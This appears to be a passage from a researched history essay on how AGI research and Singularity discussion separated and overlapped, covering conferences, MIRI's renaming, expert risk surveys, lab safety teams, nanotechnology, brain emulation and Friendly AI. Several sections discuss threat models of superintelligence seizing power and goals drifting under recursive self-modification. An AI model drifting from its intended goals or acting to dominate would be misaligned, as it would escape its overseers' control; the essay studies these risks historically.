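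Technical work also appeared at the implications workshop, where David Hart and Goertzel presented OpenCog, an open-source software framework for combining different AI methods into one system. Other speakers discussed how AI might develop ethically, how consciousness could be explained, and whether humanity would go to war over building godlike machines.

For AGI-09 in Arlington, Virginia, the organisers planned a full day on the future of AI for the Monday after the conference and included it in the registration fee. AGI Conference's call for papers, *The Future of AI*, asked whether AI would put everyone out of work, whether machines smarter than people would seize power, and whether people would have a duty to obey such machines if they were also morally better. The first advertised talk was Bringsjord's "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". People could register for the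 Monday alone or attend only the engineering sessions, which ended on Sunday.

In December 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, hosted AGI-12 and followed it with AGI Impacts, a two-day conference on the wider questions. The two conferences had largely the same audience despite their different subjects. The Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* includes, among the questions for speakers, which directions of research people should de-emphasise or avoid. The philosopher Vincent Müller, one of the organisers, wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that the AGI community had initiated the connection and that the vast majority of about 150 people at the main meeting also attended AGI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom later counted 111 participants across both events, only seven of whom had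 come just for AGI Impacts.

AGI Impacts was also harder to get into. Its reviewers accepted 11 of 39 papers, or 28%, whereas the organisers of AGI-08 had accepted 74%. Müller was anxious about rigour in a field with no experiments, and warned that its work could look "more like theological speculation than like science". He noticed that the authors in the resulting journal issue wrote about superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and that none used the word "singularity" to describe the future of AI. Only one submission had the word in its title or subtitle. By 2012, then, academics could discuss the wider questions alongside an AGI conference so long as they avoided the term "singularity".

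### The programmes for 2025 and 2026

By AGI-25, held in Reykjavik in August 2025, the main proceedings included papers of this kind. The organisers still called the event "first and foremost, a technical research conference" on its website, but they also asked there how AGI would reshape society, jobs and daily life. The award for best AGI paper was the Kurzweil Prize.

The AGI Society's call for papers for *AGI-25* lists "Broader Implications of AGI" as one of 16 suggested topics. The organisers selected 72 papers from 179 submissions, and the publisher's description of the proceedings mentions ethics and safety alongside reasoning systems and quantum computing. The second volume contains 34 papers, which dblp's *18th AGI 2025* lists alphabetically by author. Judging by their titles, about five mainly concern alignment, ethics or social effects. One of these, a roadmap for AI alignment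 and governance, appears a few pages from a study of how an insect's brain wiring might inspire neural networks, whereas in 2008 it would probably have been placed at the back of the volume.

A separate alignment workshop also took place in Reykjavik. Contributors were to give three-minute talks followed by what PhilEvents' *Visualizing AI Alignment* calls a "live coherence diagnosis".

The organisers advertised the wider questions more prominently for AGI-26, scheduled for 27 to 30 July 2026 in San Francisco, but more to ticket buyers than to prospective authors. The ticket page, AGI Conference's *AGI-26 Conference*, names "societal and ethical implications" as one of three pillars of the whole series, and Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) lists it among the programme's three core themes. The call for papers, AGI Society's *AGI-26*, is much closer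 to the 2025 call. Neurobiology and philosophy of AI are new on its list of topics, but "Broader Implications of AGI" is still a single entry, now out of 21. All three special sessions under consideration were technical: hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, predictive coding (in which a network learns by predicting its own inputs), and practical "proto-AGI" systems.

AGI-26's organizers planned a separate Investor Day on 30 July to discuss the market and the wider implications of general intelligence, according to MEXC's *AGI-26 Conference Reveals Star-Studded AI Speaker Lineup* (2026). Klein had turned to conferences two decades earlier because investors weren't interested.

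### The Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky's institute spent much of its first twelve years building a movement, and the Summit was its largest public event. Tyler Emerson, a philanthropy executive, started the Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to the press release in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008). They wanted to build a community for discussing long-term issues that might transform the world, a much broader aim than that of the AGI workshop, which began the same year.

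Despite that aim, the Summit included a good deal of AGI research. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports on the 2007 meeting in San Francisco, where Sam Adams of IBM described Joshua Blue, an attempt to build an AGI with the abilities of a three-year-old. His team had consulted developmental psychology before starting, and he argued that a learning system must forget false patterns aggressively. Goertzel described putting self-improving AI pets and babies into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people could teach them. Peter Voss thought that AIs would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five, which was too optimistic.

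Omohundro set out the four drives to the same audience six months before the Memphis workshop. James Hughes, a transhumanist, suggested that if superintelligent AIs were dangerous enough, perhaps only governments should own them, as with nuclear weapons. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was more sceptical, and pointed out that world economic output had grown fairly steadily for a century, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil replied that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, a basic iMac in 2007 cost less than an Apple II had in 1977 and did far more.

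About 600 people attended that Summit, and more than 130 attended AGI-08 in Memphis the following March. Even if everyone at AGI-08 had been to the Summit, more than three-quarters of the Summit's audience did not go to AGI-08. Later Summits regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. An AGI researcher could easily attend both events, but most people who came to hear about the Singularity would not have attended three days of papers on cognitive architectures.

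### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit. Kurzweil had co-founded the school, which taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies. It planned to expand the Summit to match its own courses, which covered energy, biotechnology, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design as well as AI. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, so the institute would need a new name.

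Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the founders set out to study the science and ethics of self-improving AI. A course on energy systems would have fitted Kurzweil's accelerating change but had little to do with Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion. After the sale, the people who used the word in these different senses no longer shared a conference or a brand.

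In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had built a large enough community and would now spend a much bigger share of its money on research. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, was taking over its rationality training. Most of the money from the Summit went into a fund for a Friendly AI team. The institute had just tried out the work in a week-long mathematics workshop with four participants, who estimated that their results were worth one to three papers.

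The institute took its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. In its market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that an organisation's activities might change. The institute therefore chose a general name, like those of university departments. The name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the turn towards technical research. The institute's mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

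Müller cited MIRI's name change as a sign that "singularity" was becoming the trademark of an ideology without academic credentials. That goes further than what MIRI itself said, since it had sold its old name and had to change it whatever academics thought of the word. But it had agreed to the sale, and it asked researchers what they would be comfortable having on their CVs. Gieryn's concept of boundary-work seems to describe part of this. The institute aligned itself with technical research but kept the question that had associated it with singularity discussion.

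That move makes it harder to describe AGI as the technical subject and the Singularity as the speculative one. By 2013 MIRI was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to work on keeping a superintelligence safe. Goertzel advised Muehlhauser that if MIRI wanted to create a field of Friendly AI research, it should do roughly what he had done for AGI. He suggested organising a conference without "Friendly AI" in the name, inviting people from many disciplines, and not assuming that MIRI's approach was the most likely to work. He also thought the field would not catch on if people saw it as only for philosophers and abstract mathematicians, and urged MIRI to build links with AGI researchers, neuroscientists and computer security experts.

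### The people who belonged to both

Goertzel had already worked for the institute he was advising. According to a page about him on the Alignment Forum, he held the title of director of research there in 2008, the year of the first AGI conference, while the institute and his company Novamente both funded OpenCog. So an institute that existed to make superintelligence safe was helping to pay for an attempt to build general intelligence, led by someone who openly disagreed with its case for Friendly AI. Novamente, in turn, was a partner of the 2008 Summit.

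Klein also worked in both communities. He persuaded Goertzel to hold AGI conferences and organised the Bethesda workshop. After the workshop, he did much of the work of starting Singularity University, which later bought the Singularity Summit. Goertzel credited Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, with making the university happen, but thought it would not have come together without six months of organising by Klein and his then wife, Susan Fonseca.

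Several other people had a place on both sides:

| Person | With the AGI researchers | With the Singularity Institute or its Summits |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Adams | Spoke at the 2006 workshop | Spoke at the 2007 Summit |
| Eric Baum | Spoke at the 2006 workshop | Announced speaker for the 2008 Summit |
| J. Storrs Hall | Spoke at the AGI-08 implications workshop | Spoke at the 2007 Summit |
| Steve Omohundro | Spoke at the AGI-08 implications workshop and AGI Impacts | Spoke at the 2007 Summit |
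| Bill Hibbard | Spoke at the AGI-08 implications workshop and AGI-12 or AGI Impacts | Won the institute's prize for AI safety and became a research associate in 2012 |
| Nick Bostrom | Spoke at AGI-12 | Spoke at a Summit |

Adams and Baum are the strongest evidence of overlap, because they were at the original technical workshop as well as the sessions on implications. But all of these people were speakers, who get invitations that ordinary audience members do not. Their presence at both shows that the organisers knew and respected one another, but not that a graduate student presenting a learning algorithm at AGI-08 had thought much about extinction.

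### What AGI researchers expected

Two surveys give some idea of what people at the AGI conferences believed. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ben's father Ted surveyed 21 people at AGI-09. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 11 were academics, six of them PhD students, and that 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. The others included a patent attorney and an administrator at a non-profit.

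AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test (passing as human in conversation) by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the paper, reported that experts disagreed strongly about the order of the milestones. Some expected Nobel-quality science before a convincing conversation, because an AI could do science without imitating human irrationality. Most experts thought that even an extra $100 billion a year in funding would make little difference, since a few capable people would first have to make theoretical breakthroughs.

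The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. Four of the 21 respondents put the probability above 60% in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most thought it mattered who built the machine. Some worried mainly about the AI and others about the people controlling it. Such questions were meant for Goertzel's other list, not his list for AGI, but nearly everyone who answered them was an AI researcher.

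The sample was tiny, and people who go to an AGI conference are likely to be optimistic about reaching AGI soon, as AI Impacts notes. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and one of the people asking the questions ran the conference series.

Müller and Bostrom had a better basis for comparison because they put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The groups were participants in AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most-cited AI authors. To avoid provoking anyone, they did not mention AGI or the Singularity in the questionnaire. By "high-level machine intelligence" they meant a machine that could match or beat the typical person in most professions.

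| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after it | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
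| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |

The years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of bad outcomes are means. Respondents estimated the figures in the last three columns assuming that someone builds high-level machine intelligence.

Attendees of the AGI conference expected AGI about ten years earlier than the most-cited AI researchers did, a small gap given how widely individual answers varied. The two groups disagreed much more about whether a Singularity would follow. The typical attendee thought superintelligence was nearly certain within a generation of AGI, while the typical most-cited researcher thought it about as likely as not.

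The AGI group also thought extreme outcomes were more likely than the most-cited authors did. On average, the AGI group gave 28% to an "extremely good" outcome and 24% to existential catastrophe, or 52% in total. The most-cited authors gave the two a combined 28% and considered a moderately good outcome the most likely. In the AGI group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, while none of the most-cited authors thought so.

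The occasion may explain some of this. The AGI group received the questionnaire about ten days after a meeting that included two days of talks on the risks of AGI, and it came from the people who had organised those talks, so the attendees may have been unusually worried when they answered. The philosophy group provides a partial check. Its members answered more than a year after their conference and were often sceptical of bold claims about AI, but they gave almost the same chance of a bad outcome. Bostrom and Müller classed both groups as "theoretical", in contrast to the "technical" groups. That label is odd for the AGI attendees, since Bostrom and Müller themselves say that the vast majority of them did technical work.

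Low response rates are another problem, especially for the Greek association, where only about one member in ten replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If many others felt as he did, the survey overstates how seriously the wider field took superintelligence. The AGI group supplied 42% of all replies, so the often-quoted overall figure, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, depends heavily on that group's answers.

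Mainstream researchers have since moved closer to the AGI group on timing. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,714 people who had published at leading AI venues gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The survey's definitions differ from Müller and Bostrom's, but in a similar survey a year earlier the median was 2060.

### Separate teams in the same company

The companies now closest to building AGI also employ people to study its consequences, so the old division between mailing lists and conferences is now partly a division between teams at the same company. Product and research teams train more capable models. Safety teams try to make the models do what people intend and to detect dangerous abilities, while policy or societal-impact teams study effects on work, politics and daily life.

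In February 2024 Google DeepMind created an organisation for AI safety and alignment, which included its existing AGI safety team. Two months later Google moved its responsible-AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. By 2025 Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, was both DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and head of its AGI safety council.

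OpenAI has repeatedly created specialist teams and then broken them up. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research teams. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. A Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone, lasted until February 2026.

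Dispersing a safety team can put its members where important decisions are made, or it can leave nobody with the time and authority to object to those decisions. An organisation chart doesn't show which happened. Leike's complaint suggests that a separate team isn't much protection either if it depends on the rest of the company for computers.

Anthropic instead created a combined Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. The institute brought together the company's researchers on societal impacts and economics and its Frontier Red Team, which tests how far models could help with cyberattacks or other serious harm. Alignment and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) stayed outside the institute. The Frontier Red Team would have been hard to place on either of Goertzel's lists, since its members need detailed technical knowledge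 of a model's capabilities to explain its possible effects on the world.

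## Nanotechnology, brain emulation and life extension

In 1999 people who wanted to bring about the Singularity had not settled on AI as the way to do it. In his charter for the Singularitarian list, Yudkowsky wrote that members would use various "ultratechnologies". He never listed them. But his examples of suitable posts include AI projects, an open-source project called NanoCad and a question about where to get an fMRI brain scan, so he evidently meant nanotechnology and brain science as well as AI. (Nanotechnology in this sense meant building things with control over individual molecules.)

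Yudkowsky already favoured intelligence enhancement over other uses of nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) told someone who had praised the subject in Fortune magazine that they had seen the promise of material abundance but missed the "far more powerful intelligence enhancement technologies". He did not think the enhanced intelligence had to be artificial. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) still imagined that the Singularity might begin with the first humans to enhance their own minds.

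The newspaper article that SL4 subscribers discussed drew on Joy's (2000) Wired essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy put AI on a level with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single escaped replicator can become many. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these technologies, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

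Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999, another physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He went back to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and found warnings he had forgotten. He now expected the main breakthrough within 20 years and thought intelligent robots possible by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up certain kinds of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that this would be much harder to verify for technologies with large commercial markets. Kurzweil later asked whether anyone was prepared to tell cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled.

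### The argument that AI comes first

Yudkowsky shared Joy's fear of nanotechnology and concluded that he should hurry. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI, and preferably 2005, because he thought that was the probable deadline for "beating other, more destructive technologies into play". A forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes an early estimate of his in which war with nanotechnological weapons would come before 2015 and a self-improving AI, most realistically, in 2020. On those dates the AI would arrive too late, and he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. ("Grey goo" is the nickname for self-copying machines that consume the living world.)

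Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence would be better than people at research, so it would quickly develop whatever technologies are possible. These would include molecular manufacturing, cures for ageing, brain emulation and the revival of frozen patients. The superintelligence might have no rival, so how it used these technologies would depend on the goals its makers had given it. It could also protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would not protect them from a superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

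This makes every other technology on the list a consequence of AI. Goertzel had won Klein over to AGI with a version of it.

The conclusion about timing depends on a comparison of risks. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 70%. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous in either order. If haste raises its risk from 30% to 44%, the advantage disappears. With risks *n* and *s*, hurrying helps only if the risk from a hurried superintelligence is below *n* + *s* − *ns*. Developing superintelligence "with great care" conflicts with developing it "as soon as possible", and Bostrom's paper doesn't specify how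 much of one to give up for the other.

According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom thought nanotechnology might lead to better computers and so to faster AI, in which case developing it first would not give people a calm period to prepare. He still believed faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk. By then, though, the date Yudkowsky had given for a nanotechnological war had arrived without one. If nothing else is about to kill everyone, the case for rushing AI is much weaker, even if AI remains the most important technology to get right.

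Bostrom's first step, from intelligence to technology, is also less secure than it looks, because research needs laboratories as well as ideas. In the forum discussion *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?*, one commenter thought that building the facilities for serious nanotechnology research could take more than a year, whereas Bostrom had suggested that the move from human-level AI to full superintelligence, with its revolutionary applications, might take days. The second step requires one system to get far ahead of everyone else, which is roughly what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about on Overcoming Bias in 2008.

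### Brain emulation as a counterexample

Even if every step of the argument holds, it is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines without specifying what it is made of. He mentions cultured brain tissue as one possibility. Whole brain emulation is a more serious one, because it could produce minds on computers without anyone working out how to design one.

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve it, scan it finely enough to trace its connections, infer from the scan how each cell behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would need excellent microscopes, a great deal of neuroscience and very large computers, but hardly any theory of intelligence, because they could copy a mathematician's brain without knowing how she proves theorems.

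An emulation would have many of the properties that make AI important in Bostrom's argument. He notes that after the first upload, further copies would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware. A laboratory could run a thousand copies of its best scientist and set them to work on AI. AI would then be a product of emulation, the reverse of the order Bostrom described.

An emulation would start with the motives of the person scanned, so its makers would have less need for a theory of how to give a machine goals. But they would have to decide whom to scan, who controls the copies and what the copies are owed. These questions belong to the wider Singularity discussion, and AGI researchers have no special expertise in them. Hanson wrote a book about a society of emulations, *The Age of Em*, and Cryonics magazine (2017) asked him to compare that society with one transformed by molecular manufacturing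 and with one that had both technologies.

Many of the AGI conference attendees Müller and Bostrom surveyed had high hopes for emulation, but by 2015 Bostrom was doubtful about that route. Open Philanthropy recorded his view that mapping all the connections in a human brain might speed up AI but would be fairly unlikely to lead to emulation. He thought such mapping might also encourage engineers to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain's design, and that this could increase existential risk. Someone trying to reach emulation first might therefore help produce a kind of AI they had hoped to avoid.

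Human brain emulation is still a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show everything about how the cells behave. Meanwhile, machine learning has produced systems that do much of what people once hoped emulations would do. The people who bet that AI would come first were right, though Bostrom's argument didn't guarantee that order.

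### Drexler, Smalley and the word "nanotechnology"

People also quarrelled over who could use the name "nanotechnology". Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, popularised the word in *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", molecular devices that would position reactive molecules precisely so that they bonded as planned. With enough assemblers, people could make almost anything cheaply and precisely. He also described how replicating assemblers might crowd out natural life, and co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies.

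Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology, and he campaigned for a national research programme. But in *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fingers", which would also be made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

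Four letters between the two men appeared in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. The introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, explains that Smalley also worried that speculation about the field's dangers, as in Joy's essay, threatened public support for it.

Drexler called the fingers argument a straw man because he had never proposed picking up single atoms. An assembler would position whole molecules, and like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) it would need no fingers. Smalley agreed that a device using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. The Foresight Institute later emphasized this agreement, but Smalley had also objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that nothing that works that way can make a silicon crystal, steel, or most of the other materials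 of modern industry. He wanted Drexler to describe any enzyme chemistry he knew of that worked without water.

Drexler replied that he was describing a computer-controlled factory. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and the machine would make them react by holding them in place, without a liquid to carry them around. This would also keep them away from molecules they shouldn't react with. The attraction was speed, because moving parts a million times smaller can repeat their motions a million times as often, which raises a factory's output per kilogram in proportion. Drexler thought that a country which neglected the technology would in effect be disarming unilaterally.

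Smalley rejected the idea that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the desired reaction. He compared it to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had found no convincing argument anywhere in Drexler's writings that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. He ended by describing a visit to schools near Houston, where he had read 30 essays by pupils. Nearly half took self-replicating nanobots for granted, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote.

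Drexler was right about fingers, since Smalley had refuted a design that nobody was proposing. Smalley's question about the list of reactions was good, and Drexler would have done better to answer it with a few worked examples than with general principles and references to his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. But Smalley went too far when he took the lack of a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, since a design that nobody has yet worked out may still be possible. Drexler twice asked for an independent scientific review, which would have been a more sensible way to settle the matter than an exchange of letters.

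Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help overcome poverty, pollution and disease. With three years left in the decade, the molecular factories Drexler proposed still exist only as designs.

Smalley's side won the funding. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was taking shape by 2000, mostly supported chemistry and materials science. It benefited from the excitement Drexler had created but left out both him and his warnings. Drexler had by then started to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing", because so many people were using "nanotechnology" for other things. His supporters felt that the field had exploited his ideas. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to him, argued that politicians who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential had his vision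 in mind, and would have been less interested in "stain-free nano-pants".

### Cryonics, and what Muehlhauser learned

Cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine has given up on them, depends on other technologies in the Singularity discussion. Its customers hope that future doctors will repair the damage, perhaps with molecular machines, or that someone will scan the preserved brain and emulate it. Some of the same people are involved in cryonics and nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle, whose computational work on molecular machinery Drexler cited against Smalley, was on the editorial board of Cryonics magazine in 2017. Cryonics magazine (2017) profiled Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, as a fellow cryonicist. In the same issue, Alexandre Erler argued for a separate research programme aimed at biological survival. Good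 preservation of the brain's structure might be enough for someone who hopes to wake up as software, but not for someone who wants their own body back.

By 2017 Muehlhauser had left MIRI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was studying how young fields grow. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the new field of research on risks from advanced AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, he groups cryonics with molecular nanotechnology as fields that stayed very small. Only about 250 people had been cryopreserved since the 1960s.

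He noticed that in both fields the early advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. This annoyed cryobiologists and chemists, who saw ideas with little scientific backing get more attention than their own research. Some of them wrongly assumed that the attention had also brought money. The advocates were also dismissive of these scientists, the people they most needed to recruit. The scientists then reacted as Gieryn would have predicted. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until threatened with a lawsuit, changed a society's bylaws to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own.

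That account comes from one of the injured parties, and Muehlhauser allowed that the fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. The two cases share both faults, so they can't show which explanation is right. DNA nanotechnology is a useful comparison. Ned Seeman spent about 20 years building structures out of DNA, which made impressive demonstrations but had no practical use. Better tools then drew in many other groups in the early 2000s. Seeman produced results before the excitement, as Muehlhauser would have advised, but he had also chosen something a chemist could make, which may have mattered more.

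Bostrom saw a benefit in making cryonics and anti-ageing research more respectable, whether or not the fields made technical progress. He told Open Philanthropy that people who expect to be alive in the distant future might take its risks more seriously.

### Back again, as products of AI

These technologies have since returned to serious discussion, mostly as things that AI might invent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They describe consequences that would have been familiar on the Extropians mailing list, including much longer healthy lives, digital minds that may deserve rights, and "atomically precise manufacturing", which is a third name for Drexler's idea. They cite the ribosome as evidence that some version of it is possible, and suggest that biologists might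 start from living machinery and engineer steadily less natural forms. Smalley had used the ribosome to show what such machinery could not make, and his objection about water still applies to the first stages of that route.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also try to estimate how much the need for experiments would slow progress. In their model, achieving a century of progress in ten years takes roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort, which they raise tenfold, to 10,000, to allow for laboratories and equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold, which seems far more than enough. The tenfold allowance is the weak point, because if the only way to find out whether a drug adds 20 years to human life is to wait and see, more thinking can't replace the wait. They acknowledge that drug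 trials are hard to speed up, but reply that average progress could still be explosive with no advance in medicine. Their forecast therefore survives the objection, even if AI doesn't deliver the life extension that some people hoped for.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the older view that people need only solve the problem of an AI's goals and a well-behaved superintelligence will take care of the rest. They argue that some dangers, such as new biological weapons, may arrive before a superintelligence exists to help. They add that agreements to share power or divide the resources of space may be possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead. They also want people to start designing laws for digital minds now, since the first decisions about such minds may be hard to reverse.

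## Questions that fall on both sides of the line

Moderators can sort most questions easily. For example, the technical questions about AGI include how the vigilance setting in Grossberg's network affects what it learns, and the wider questions include whether only governments should own superintelligent machines, as Hughes suggested at the 2007 Summit.

Three tests help explain the difference. The design test is whether you need to know how a system works to answer the question. The builder test is whether the people making the system could act on the answer. The substitution test is whether the answer would still hold for a technology other than AI, such as nanotechnology. You can't explain vigilance without describing the network, a builder can raise or lower it, and the answer applies only to networks of that kind. Hughes's proposal requires little knowledge of AI, a programmer can't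 carry it out, and he borrowed it from nuclear weapons.

A technical AGI question should therefore get the answers yes, yes and no, and a wider Singularity question should get no, no and yes. Some questions get a different pattern, and others get the technical pattern but end up on the Singularity list anyway.

### Friendly AI: proof or probability

Michael Wilson, director of research and development at Bitphase AI, discussed Friendly AI with Matt Mahoney on Goertzel's Singularity list. They wanted to know how anyone could check that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself.

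Wilson wanted a proof that an AI would stay Friendly, but he feared that a full proof might be impossibly difficult and that designers might have to settle for a hybrid theory. They would prove some constraints on what the AI could do, then calculate, perhaps with the help of experiments, that it would very probably stay Friendly within those constraints. Mahoney thought this was still risky. He also wondered whether "hybrid" meant an AGI with an ordinary computer attached, and Wilson explained that it referred to the theory used to check the machine.

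Mahoney made a good argument about the attached computer anyway. Suppose someone builds an AGI modeled on the brain, with poor short-term memory and unreliable arithmetic. A person can solve more problems with pencil and paper than without, and far more with control of a network of millions of computers. An AGI with that control could program the network to build a more powerful AGI. Its makers would have to get the goals right, and so would the AGI and the AGI it built. A mistake at any step would ruin the result.

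Wilson agreed and thought this was a serious problem for probabilistic methods, because any real uncertainty compounds as the AI modifies itself. If each modification preserves the goals with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* modifications preserve them with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is about 0.37. For 100 modifications to have a 99% chance of preserving the goals, each one would need to preserve them with a probability of about 0.9999.

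The overall chance of success depends heavily on whether the modifications succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on one theory that has a 99% chance of being sound, they may succeed or fail together, and the overall chance is then 99%. Later systems might also be better than earlier ones at preserving their goals. If the risk of failure starts at 1% and halves with every modification, the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving however many modifications follow. Wilson allowed that an AI might fix flaws in the original theory, but it would need an accurate description of what the theory was supposed to do. An AI whose goals had already drifted might also see nothing to fix.

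Designers could avoid the compounding by proving that every version of the AI would approve only successors with the same goals. The Löbian obstacle, which the 2014 email group planned to study, is one reason to doubt that an AI could prove this about a successor that reasons the same way. Any such proof would also depend on assumptions about the hardware and what counts as Friendly. Wilson wanted many layers of redundancy even with a proof.

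The answers for this discussion are yes, yes and no. The participants had to talk about how an AI modifies itself, and a builder could choose a design that was easier to verify. The formula *pⁿ* would apply equally well to self-replicating nanomachines, but those machines have no goals to preserve. Wilson and Mahoney were having a technical discussion on the list meant for the other subject. People probably associated Friendly AI with the Singularity because Friendly AI is meant to protect humanity. The two men could argue productively about verification without settling the wider question of what humans would want the goals to be.

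### Recursive self-improvement, argued from history

Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps make a better one, is harder to place because people have studied it in such different ways. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI later published their posts as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

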